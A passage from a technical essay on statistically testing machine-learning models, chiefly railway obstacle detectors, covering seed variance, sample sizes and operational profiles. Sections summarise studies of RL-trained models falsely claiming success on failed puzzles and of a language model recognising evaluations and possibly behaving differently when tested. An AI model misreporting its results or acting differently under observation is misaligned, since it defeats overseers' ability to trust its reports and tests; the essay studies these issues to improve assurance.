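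An average rate may carry over better, though fine-tuning can shift it too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on two collections of harmless questions and answers, with five seeds for each combination. After each of five epochs, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The widest gap came after four epochs, when a model with a billion parameters fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. If the five models were equally harmful, a gap this wide would be unusual in a single comparison with 440 requests. However, it is the widest of many comparisons, so it probably overstates the usual effect of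 the seed.

The average score of one training run is sometimes a poor guide to the average score of another. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained control programs for a robot arm on the same 50 demonstrations with four different seeds. The four versions of one program succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, mainly because some versions often failed to start moving. If all four had the same success rate, chance would produce a spread this wide only about 2% of the time. The four versions of another program differed no more than chance would explain.

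### Do larger models vary less?

Most of these experiments used small models, and deployed models are often far larger. If larger models learn more of the patterns in the data, separate runs could produce more similar models.

In some results, larger models differ less between seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Late in training, the larger models slowly became more similar across seeds, but the smallest never did. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the share of correct programs had a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for models with 7 billion parameters, and at most 0.5 for those with 32 billion.

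Other results are mixed. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with a larger classifier that had seen far more images in pretraining. Two runs disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary images, down from 16%, and on 25% of ObjectNet images, down from 51%. The comparison is biased towards the larger model, because its 30 runs shared one pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. Even so, its accuracy on low-contrast images varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8 for the smaller model.

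Chang and colleagues also repeated their comparison with smaller models. The gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that did not was 0.204 with 150 million parameters, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with a billion. The gap may shrink modestly as models grow, but three sizes of one recipe cannot establish a trend. They stopped at a billion because the comparison needs several pretraining runs, and a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 15,000 GPU-hours.

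*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides indirect evidence at that size. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three seeds. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment described as having 90% survival to one described as having 10% mortality. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, and the seed had a smaller effect. This agrees with Chang and colleagues on the importance of pretraining. But the two pretrained models differed in design and data as well as random variation, so the study does not show what a second pretraining run on the same data would change.

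### Behaviour that reinforcement learning does not reward

Developers of large language models now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring results more likely. The score often measures only whether the task succeeded, which leaves much of the model's other behaviour underspecified.

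The ability that training rewards can be quite repeatable across runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model that carries out multi-step computer tasks. The runs' average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on familiar kinds of task and from 26.5% to 28.5% on unfamiliar ones.

Unrewarded behaviour can vary far more between runs than the score does. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had learned to admit failed attempts before reinforcement learning, which then rewarded it only for solving the puzzle. Across 20 runs, the resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

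This variation would matter a great deal to a supervisor who relies on such admissions, because the dangerous event is then a wrong answer without an admission. A model that solves 42% of the puzzles would give such an answer on about 6% of all the puzzles at one end of the range and 43% at the other. The supervisor could not detect this danger from the average over runs, because the models admitted 63% of their failures on average after training, compared with 68% before.

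Very small changes produced such differences. When Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only how the program grouped its additions, admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. They also ran eight tests in which they resumed training ten times from one state saved halfway through, with new randomness in the model's attempts. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88% in the test with the widest spread, but the spread was usually much smaller.

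To find the cause, the researchers replaced admissions of failure with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, its frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. They then trained the model to use the phrase after one marker in the prompt and to omit it after another. At the end of training, the model followed this rule perfectly in 19 of 20 runs. A wide spread can therefore arise for any behaviour that training leaves loosely specified, not only for admitting failure.

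The effect persisted in larger models here too. Admission rates varied widely across 19 runs at 7 billion parameters and eight at 32 billion, although the share of puzzles solved also varied more at those sizes. Smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show such a large spread. All the tasks were artificial, so the results do not show how common the problem is in commercial systems.

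Two other experiments also found differences between seeds, though with fewer runs or less detail. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's actions depend on the reasoning it writes down. With a reward for accuracy alone, three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the sign of the effect varied between runs. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), some seeds began to give harmful advice several hundred steps later in reinforcement learning than others, and some had not begun by the end of training. No single run follows the average curve over seeds, which rises gradually.

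Developers can reduce the variation by constraining the behaviour, most directly by rewarding the behaviour they want, if they have thought of it and can score it reliably. Feng and colleagues tried a broader method, a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version whenever an attempt fails. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate from 19 to 9 percentage points, but the models solved fewer puzzles. In models with 7 billion, it reduced the standard deviation from 28 to 9 points, and the share of puzzles solved rose by about 7 points. These larger models still falsely claimed success in 14% of their failures, compared with 27% without the penalty.

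## Testing the trained model that will be deployed

Two models trained by the same procedure can fail at different rates and on different inputs, so the most direct evidence about the model to be used on the train comes from testing that model. The tester draws demands from the operational profile, counts the failures, and works out which values of p(h) are compatible with the count.

### How many obstacles a test needs

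As in the lottery example, a frozen model passes n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p(h))ⁿ. For 95% confidence in a limit p₀, (1 − p₀)ⁿ must be no greater than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀), rounded up

| Limit p₀ | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
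| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Both columns refer to frequentist confidence. When the limit p₀ is small, ln(1 − p₀) is very close to −p₀, so the tester needs about 3/p₀ demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/p₀ for 99%. IEC (2000) gives the same approximations in an annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508 that covers software with a record of use.

Showing that the model meets the safe.trAIn target of 1% therefore requires testing it on 299 obstacles without a miss. If hardware faults reduce the model's share of that target to 0.8%, the required number rises to 373.

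The formula does not include the size of the network or the number of pixels, which is the main advantage of random sampling over trying to cover every possible input. The IEC annex also considers a safety shutdown that depends on two measured variables, and spaces the tests evenly, about 1% of the range apart. That takes 100², or 10,000, tests. Ten variables would take 100¹⁰ tests, and a camera image has millions of variables. A random sample shows how often the train is likely to meet a failing input, although it will not find every such input.

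### Good models that fail the test

A detector that misses 0.5% of obstacles is twice as good as the 1% target requires, yet it passes the failure-free test only 22% of the time. Statisticians call the probability that a test accepts such a model its power. A longer test that tolerates a few misses has more power. Every test in this table accepts a detector with a 1% miss rate at most 5% of the time:

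| Misses allowed | Obstacles needed | Chance that a detector missing 0.1% fails | Chance that a detector missing 0.5% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% | 68% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% | 61% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.1% | 43% |
| 10 | 1,693 | under 0.1% | 23% |

A developer with an excellent detector can choose the short test. If the detector is only somewhat better than the target, the developer should collect more obstacles, because the detector would probably be rejected on the short test.

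The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, turns any number of failures into an upper limit for p(h). With k failures in n demands, the upper limit p_U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p_Uⁱ × (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i demands out of n. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the failure-free test. For the detector that missed 14 of 2,000 obstacles, the upper limit at 95% frequentist confidence is 1.09%, so the test does not show that the detector meets the 1% target. With 12 misses, the limit would have been 0.97%, which meets the target.

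The tester has to fix the number of obstacles and the number of permitted misses before the test. Adding obstacles after a disappointing result gives a bad model another chance to pass, and so does repeating the test with newly trained models.

### What Hoeffding's inequality costs

Some proposals for certifying neural networks use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial calculation. It limits how far the average of n independent outcomes, each between 0 and 1, can fall below its expected value:

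probability of an average at least t too low ≤ exp(−2nt²)

If the tester sees no failures, the observed rate is p₀ below the limit, so t = p₀. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/(2p₀²).

| Limit p₀ | Exact calculation | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 150 million |

The inequality requires so many demands because it allows for any outcomes between 0 and 1, including those with the largest possible variance, 1/4. A failure that happens once in 10,000 demands has a variance of only about 1/10,000. The probability that a model at that limit would complete 150 million demands without a failure is about e^−15,000, far below the permitted 5%. The extra demands are unnecessary, because the exact calculation is equally rigorous for counts of failures.

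### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, apply Hoeffding's inequality to a much stricter limit. They want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability and the disturbances it covers, and a statistical tool to check the finished model against that decision. Their example is an automatic braking system for cars, with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹, taken from aviation, at 99% confidence. They write that the inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it.

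At 10⁻⁹, the inequality requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, images for a test without failures. A computer that checked a million images a second would need 73,000 years, so no developer could complete the test. The exact calculation requires 4.6 billion images, which the same computer would check in 77 minutes if that many labelled images were available. Levy and Perl warn that the inequality is conservative and may lead developers to give up models that are safe enough.

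A sharper inequality would correct the sample size but not the underlying measurement. For each image, the tool RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) makes many small random changes and records the highest confidence that the network gives to a wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these values, after a transformation if necessary, and uses the tail to estimate the failure probability. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of practical size contains no values. In one comparison on text, RoMA estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. This error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the limit of 10⁻⁹.

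The tool also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. A detector that overlooks one pedestrian in 20 could still get a perfect score, because the overlooked pedestrians never enter the calculation. The limit is per operating hour, while the tool measures a probability per image, and a camera takes many thousands of images an hour. The braking example contains no measured data, so it gives no evidence that the method works at this level. In the proposal's first step, an authority sets the limit publicly before anyone tests the model. This step does not depend on RoMA or Hoeffding's inequality, so it is useful with any test.

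### Drawing demands from the operational profile

Every calculation so far assumes that the test demands come from the operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of test demands be identical to the operational profile, not just similar. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never occurs in the operating record. At a new site it occurs occasionally, and each time the software stops doing its job, even though the two sites differ in only this one input.

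The mathematics does tolerate a small difference. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of demands, which statisticians call the total variation distance. Then

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate under the test distribution + d

Equality holds in the worst case, when the model fails on all the demands that the test underrepresents. With a target of 1% and d = 0.5 percentage points, the tester has to establish 0.5%, which takes 598 obstacles rather than 299. If d is 1 percentage point or more, the tester can't establish the target from this inequality with any number of obstacles. For a limit of one in 10,000, d has to stay below 0.01 percentage points, so Ladkin and Littlewood's strict requirement is hardly an exaggeration in practice.

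A tester who knows how often each kind of demand occurs can correct a lopsided sample by weighting the results. Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while another with the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%, and both testers would have found this figure by weighting their results to match that ratio.

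On a railway, the kinds of demand are combinations of weather, light, track layout, signals, crossing roads and people. Listing a probability for every combination is impractical. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify how common each single feature is and how features depend on one another, for example that low temperatures are more likely in winter. An algorithm then fills in the rest of the joint probability distribution, from which testers can draw representative cases. The method makes the assumed profile explicit, so others can criticise it. It doesn't measure how often people lie on the track in fog, and any error in that figure adds to d.

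Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that representative image sets are possible in most fields. Developers usually choose categories, decide how many images each should have, and fill them from web searches or with a camera. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. They express the problem with a formula from survey theory:

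mean squared error = average of ρ² × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

N is the number of images that could occur, n is the number tested, σ² is the variance of the model's correctness across images, and ρ is the correlation between an image being in the test and the model getting it right. In a random sample, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), and the error shrinks as n grows. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that with ρ = 0.1, testing half of all possible images would be only as accurate as testing a random sample of 100. They conclude that developers would have to test at least half of the possible images.

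This conclusion goes too far. An inequality that they quote themselves limits the average of ρ² to about n/N when n is small, so for a billion images out of 10²⁰ a typical ρ is at most 0.000003. A simpler but still serious problem remains, because a bias in selecting images does not shrink as the test grows. For example, if photographers stay at home in fog, ten times as many photographs will still contain no fog.

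Goldman and Tsotsos accept that a random sample sometimes arises naturally, as with all the X-rays that one hospital takes in a year, provided the next year's are similar. A train that records everything in front of it for a year would give a similar sample for one line. The recordings would be good evidence about false alarms, because nearly all of them would show a clear track, but poor evidence about misses, because regional trains rarely meet obstacles. Testers therefore have to stage most of the obstacles and choose details such as how many should be lying down.

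Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) also examine the network's internal structure in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, which concerns obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They analyse the network's layers mathematically to divide the possible images into classes, and use these classes in a statistical test that estimates the remaining error probability and an upper confidence limit for it. The classes help to reveal whether a test has left part of the network's behaviour unexamined. The tester still needs an operational profile to know how often each class occurs on the line, because the network's structure doesn't contain this information.

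Peleska and colleagues calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for the complete detection system, which has three camera units with two channels each. The calculation assumes that the redundant parts fail independently. The result applies only up to 120 km/h, because they found no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

### Independent outcomes, correct labels and unseen data

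The IEC annex requires test runs to be independent with respect to the cause of a failure. Suppose a tester has 300 images, ten of each of 30 people. If the detector finds each person either in all ten images or in none, the test has only 30 independent outcomes and supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 9.5% instead of 1%. The loss is smaller when the correlation between tests is weaker. In one example, IEC counts only every hundredth of 7.5 million recorded runs as meeting the conditions.

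Earlier demands can also influence later ones through a computer's memory. Ladkin and Littlewood mention the Linux operating system, which leaves some memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, so a new run does not start from a defined state. An obstacle detector that tracks objects from image to image also has memory. The tester can reset this memory before each obstacle, provided that it would also be reset in operation on the line, or treat the whole approach to an obstacle as one demand.

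A test also needs a reliable way to recognise failures. If the people who label recordings overlook a fifth of the obstacles that the detector misses, a detector with a true miss rate of 1% appears to miss only 0.8%, and the failure-free test needs 373 obstacles instead of 299. Conversely, if one label in 1,000 marks an obstacle where there is none, even a perfect detector will seem to miss about 30 in a test of 30,000. The judging model in Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment often made this second kind of error. Testers naturally re-examine apparent failures, but this corrects only the mistakes that count against the model, so they should also re-examine a random sample of apparent successes.

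The operator must install exactly the model that passed the test, with the same cameras and image processing. Even then, the software may respond to something that nobody listed as an input. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation. The assessors jammed the navigation signal, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

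Finally, the test obstacles must be new to the model, because finding obstacles it saw in training proves very little. If 100 of the 299 test obstacles also appeared in training, the other 199 support only a weaker limit of 1.5%. Near-copies cause the same problem, for example when the developers randomly divide the frames of a film of one track worker between the training and test sets, so that both contain almost identical images. Reserving whole days and whole stretches of line for the test prevents this.

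### Behaviour under test and in use

An image detector may respond differently in a test, without any awareness of being tested, because the conditions differ from those in normal service. For example, staged obstacles may be dummies in clean clothes, photographed through freshly wiped lenses. The tester can reduce such differences by using the ordinary train and cameras, and people in ordinary clothing.

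The problem is harder for a language model, because it can recognise a test from its content and so may act differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

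In the worst case, such a model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, so those tests give no evidence about how it behaves otherwise. Only about 12 of 299 successful tests would then count, and they would support an upper limit of 22% on the failure rate rather than 1%. The true loss of evidence is probably smaller, because the model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, and it may also consider this during real work.

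cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal states during automated audits, and a judging model rated whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found this in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for the company's Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the behaviour changed, or in which direction. An assessor would need that estimate to correct a failure rate.

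One alternative is to count failures in real use, but someone has to notice them. The technical report behind the AISI article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), tracks the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable. It found that many of these are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Failure-free hours for each SIL

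For functions that work continuously, the assessor counts hours instead of demands. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), so 95% frequentist confidence in a limit λ₀ takes

t = ln(20)/λ₀, or about 3/λ₀

Operating records can supply these hours, and engineers then call the software proven in use. Published tables disagree about how many hours each SIL requires:

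| SIL | Highest permitted rate per hour | Hours calculated from that rate | Hours in IEC's table | Time for 200 trains to run the hours in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 million | about 4 months |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 30 million | 3 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300 million | 30 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 3 billion | 300 years |

The last column assumes that each train runs 5,000 hours a year. Ladkin and Littlewood give the hours in the third column. IEC's figures are ten times as large because they start from the lowest rate in each SIL's range instead of the highest.

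Braband and Schäbe ask for 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. Their SIL 1 figure matches IEC's table, but their SIL 4 figure matches the calculation from the highest permitted failure rate. Under either rule, the SIL 4 figure should be 1,000 times the SIL 1 figure, not 100 times. For SIL 1, 300,000 hours are enough because the standard permits one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* confirms. Three million hours are enough to establish the limit for SIL 2.

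IEC allows developers to add up hours from several sites only if every site runs the same version under a similar operational profile and has an effective system for reporting failures. Ladkin and Littlewood have heard from assessors that many developers skip such conditions and simply "put in the numbers". They discuss a client with 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than three times the requirement for SIL 3. They reject the client's claim because future use would have to repeat exactly the input sequences in the record. That objection is too strict, since two samples from the same distribution can have no sequences in common. The client's difficulty is to show that future inputs will come from the same distribution.

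### Why the strictest limits are out of reach

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish the failure rates such software needs. The usual limit for a critical aircraft function is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Showing that software meets this limit with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand computers running in parallel, it would still take about 342 years.

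Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict the future failure rate from the failures found and corrected so far. They concluded that these models can't remove the need for excessive testing either. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They pointed out that, without strong prior evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest".

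The argument is weaker for an obstacle detector with a limit per demand. Even SIL 4 permits one failure in 10,000 demands, which takes about 30,000 obstacles to demonstrate, and the safe.trAIn target takes 299. A computer can also process recorded images much faster than a train would meet the obstacles, so testing is limited by the supply of representative, correctly labelled obstacles rather than by computing time. But for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, faster computers help only if someone can also supply billions of hours of realistic input.

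### Estimating rarer failures

When direct testing would take too long, developers can concentrate on the demands that cause most failures. In importance sampling, they draw test demands from a distribution Q that contains more difficult cases than the operational profile P, and correct for this by weighting each failure:

estimated p(h) = (1/n) × Σ fail(h, xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Suppose that people lying down in fog make up one demand in 1,000, and that a detector misses 5% of them but nothing else. Its failure rate is then 5 in 100,000, and a tester would need about 500,000 ordinary demands to expect 25 failures. The tester can also expect 25 failures from a test of 1,000 demands if half of them are people lying down in fog. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 5 in 100,000.

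The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. The other 500 demands represent 99.9% of what the train will meet, and 500 successes support an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate for them, which is 120 times the estimated failure rate. Importance sampling therefore gives a precise estimate here but no comparably tight upper bound, unless the developers have other reasons to believe that the detector is reliable in ordinary conditions. They must also know P(x) for the difficult cases, because if people lie in fog twice as often as assumed, the true rate is twice the estimate.

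Levy and Perl similarly divide their failure budget by condition, weighting glare, lens damage and sensor noise by how often each occurs. Sensor noise is always present, so its weight is 1 and the division does not loosen the requirement for it. The tester still has to show a failure rate no higher than 10⁻⁹.

Hardware engineers often shorten tests by increasing the load until a component breaks, then calculate how long it would last under normal load. A tester could likewise make the fog denser until the detector misses everyone. Goldman and Tsotsos object that such accelerated testing requires engineers to understand why the component fails. With a neural network, many causes of failure may interact, and testers usually know only the failures that earlier, possibly biased tests revealed.

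Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, works with near misses instead. Suppose that a detector gives each obstacle a score between 0 and 1 and reports it if the score is at least 0.5. In a test of 10,000 obstacles it misses none, but 100 score below 0.85. For many distributions, the amounts by which values pass a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The estimated probability of a miss is then

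0.01 × (1 + ξ × 0.35/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The factor 0.01 is the share of obstacles that score below 0.85, and 0.35 is the further drop in score that would result in a miss. The scale σ measures how far the low scores typically fall below 0.85, and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out.

With σ = 0.05 and ξ close to zero, the estimate is about 9 in a million. But 100 low scores determine ξ only to within a standard error of about 0.1. Even with σ held fixed, the estimate ranges from 0.06 in a million at ξ = −0.1 to 50 in a million at ξ = 0.1, a factor of more than 800.

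The method also assumes that misses are more extreme versions of the near misses. This is plausible for people disappearing into fog, because their scores fall gradually. The assumption fails for a detector that gives every standing person a high score and every person lying between the rails a score near zero. If the test contains no one lying down, the 100 low scores contain no evidence of those misses.

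## Choosing among runs and accepting a training procedure

Developers often train a model many times and install the one with the best score. That score is misleading, because the chance of a lucky result grows with the number of runs. Developers may also study many runs to show that a training procedure is dependable enough that its later models need less testing.

### The best of 100 runs

Suppose that a developer trains 100 classifiers like those in Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, tests them all on the same images and keeps the best. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The highest of 100 normally distributed values lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 0.37 points better than a typical run. Real differences between the runs have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. With s for the standard deviation of the scores,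 τ for that of the real differences, and c = 2.51,

apparent gain = c × s

real gain = c × τ²/s

The real gain is 0.018 points, about a twentieth of the apparent one. The other 0.35 points come from the choice of test images and disappear on new data.

Repeating the training is worthwhile only if τ is a large part of s. Jordan found that it was for the unstable fine-tuning of BERT-large, but not for BERT-base. Among 1,000 runs of BERT-base, the 15% that scored best on one set of sentences scored only 0.09 points above average on another set.

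Even for BERT-large, the best run's score can exaggerate the benefit of repeating the training. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the model 625 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their best run scored 77.3% on only 277 examples, while earlier publications had reported about 70% for the same model. If every run had a true accuracy of 70%, the calibration formula (variance equals the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of examples) would give the scores a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the best of 625 would score about 77% by chance. Some runs did collapse, so part of the benefit was real, but the best score does not show how much.

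The same bias affects claims about good seeds. On each of four tasks, Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seeds for the starting weights, and did the same for the data order. They found all eight differences statistically significant (p < 0.05). But comparing the best and worst of 15 or 25 equally good seeds typically gives a p-value of 0.01 to 0.02, and only three of the eight p-values are far below that.

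### Repeated attempts at an acceptance test

Luck is more dangerous when a model only has to pass. Suppose the limit on p(h) is 5%, which takes 59 demands without a failure at 95% frequentist confidence. A model that fails on 6% of demands should be rejected, and it passes with a probability of only 0.94⁵⁹, or 2.6%. If the developer retrains after each rejection, and every new model is equally bad, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is

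1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁰ = 41%

This can happen without anyone cheating, because a team that changes a setting after each failed test and tries again gets the same 20 chances.

The simplest remedy is to separate choosing from testing. The developer compares any number of models on development data, freezes one, and tests it once on 59 new demands. The number of discarded models then does not affect the test's error probability, because only the frozen model is tested.

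If the developer wants to submit several models, the test has to be stricter. With 20 attempts, each bad model's probability of passing must be at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, to keep the probability that any bad model passes within 5%. This takes 117 demands, which is ln(0.0025)/ln(0.95) rounded up.

| Attempts allowed | Failure-free demands for a 5% limit | Failure-free demands for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
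| 1 | 59 | 299 |
| 5 | 90 | 459 |
| 20 | 117 | 597 |
| 100 | 149 | 757 |

The number of test obstacles required grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. But good models also fail larger tests more often. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles has a 55% chance of passing the 59-obstacle test and a 31% chance of passing the 117-obstacle test.

The developers can test all 20 models on the same 117 obstacles, since the calculation does not require the models' results to be independent. But the results must not influence later models. Once the developers look at a missed obstacle and add similar images to the training data, they need new obstacles for the next attempt.

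A developer who doesn't know in advance how many attempts they will need can halve the permitted error probability each time, starting at 2.5%, then 1.25%, 0.625% and so on. The total stays below 5% however many attempts they make. For a 5% limit on the failure rate, the first attempt then requires 72 new demands without a failure, the second 86 and the third 99.

### What the discarded runs reveal

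An assessor can apply these corrections only if the developer has recorded the failed attempts. The failures are also evidence about the model that passed. Suppose that good runs miss 0.1% of obstacles, bad runs miss 6%, and only one of 20 models passes the 59-obstacle test. A good model would have a 94% chance of passing, so if half the runs were good, about ten of the 20 should have passed. A single pass fits best with a procedure in which fewer than 3% of runs are good. In that case, the model that passed is about as likely to be bad as good.

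The assessor therefore needs a list of every run the developer started, including those that crashed or were stopped early. Each entry should give the seed, the settings, the versions of the code and data, and, if the developer rejected the model, the reason. The list also has to cover choices within a run. Dodge and colleagues evaluated their models up to ten times per epoch for three epochs. A developer who follows that schedule and keeps the best saved version from each run is choosing among up to 30 candidates each time.

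A second list should record every use of the acceptance data and the result. The list is easiest to trust if the assessor keeps the data and runs the tests. The assessor can also draw the seed after the developer has fixed the procedure, which prevents the developer from trying seeds in private and submitting the one that happened to give the best result.

### 59 passing runs out of 59

A railway that retrains its detector every month could avoid a full test each time by showing that nearly all runs of the training procedure yield acceptable models. If a share q of runs pass a given test, m independent runs all pass with probability qᵐ. For q = 0.95 and m = 59, this is 4.8%. If 59 runs out of 59 pass, the developer can therefore state with 95% frequentist confidence that at least 95% of all runs would pass. The same calculation applies to a frozen model that handles 59 out of 59 demands correctly.

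Developers usually train only a handful of runs. If they train five and all five pass, they can conclude only that at least 55% of runs would pass. That share rises to 74% with ten passes out of ten and 86% with 20 out of 20. Showing that at least 99% of runs would pass takes 299 runs, all of which must pass. If one run fails, showing a share of 95% takes 93 runs instead of 59.

The 59 runs must differ in everything that will differ between future runs, including the data and any search for the best settings. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible at once. This makes the individual scores more variable but the average more accurate, because the runs no longer share one lucky or unlucky choice. Repeating the search for settings in every run would be best, but they found that searching once and varying everything else came close with about a fiftieth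 of the computation.

### When each pass is itself uncertain

A bad model can pass a test, but this weakens the statement about runs only slightly. In the test with 59 demands, a model with p(h) above 5% passes at most 4.9% of the time. So if at least 95% of runs would pass, at most 5.3% of runs can produce a model with p(h) above 5%.

The greater difficulty is that good models often fail the test. If every run has a p(h) of 1%, well within the 5% limit, each has only a 55% chance of passing, and 59 passes in a row are practically impossible. Testing all 59 runs takes 3,481 demands, and the models would need a failure rate of about 0.02% to have an even chance of completing them without a failure.

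It is more efficient to count the failures and use a model with two levels. At the upper level, each run draws its p(h) from a distribution with mean μ, the procedure failure rate, and standard deviation τ. At the lower level, the developer tests the model on n demands of its own, and the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The observed failure rate of a single run then has the variance

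τ² + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/n

Here τ² is the variance between runs and the rest is sampling error. Averaging over m runs divides the whole expression by m. Adding demands therefore reduces only the sampling error, while adding runs reduces both.

Suppose that μ is about 1%, that training a model costs as much as testing it on 100 obstacles, and that the budget would pay for 6,000 obstacles. The table gives the standard error of the estimated procedure failure rate, in percentage points, for a large and a small spread between runs:

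| Runs | Obstacles per run | Standard error if τ is 0.5 points | Standard error if τ is 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,900 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The best number of demands per run follows from minimising the variance for a fixed budget:

n = √(cost of a run / cost of a demand) × √(μ(1 − μ) − τ²) / τ

This gives about 200 obstacles for the large spread and 2,000 for the small one. The developer needs a rough value of τ from pilot runs and can use the estimator of the between-run variance to get it. A single run gives no information about τ, so even a developer who expects a small spread should train several models.

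Testing all the models on the same obstacles requires fewer obstacles, but it introduces an error that more runs cannot reduce. In the extreme case, every run fails on the same 1% of obstacles. Testing a hundred runs on the same 300 obstacles then gives no better an estimate of the procedure failure rate than testing one, because the only uncertainty is how many of those difficult obstacles are among the 300.

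### Rare bad runs

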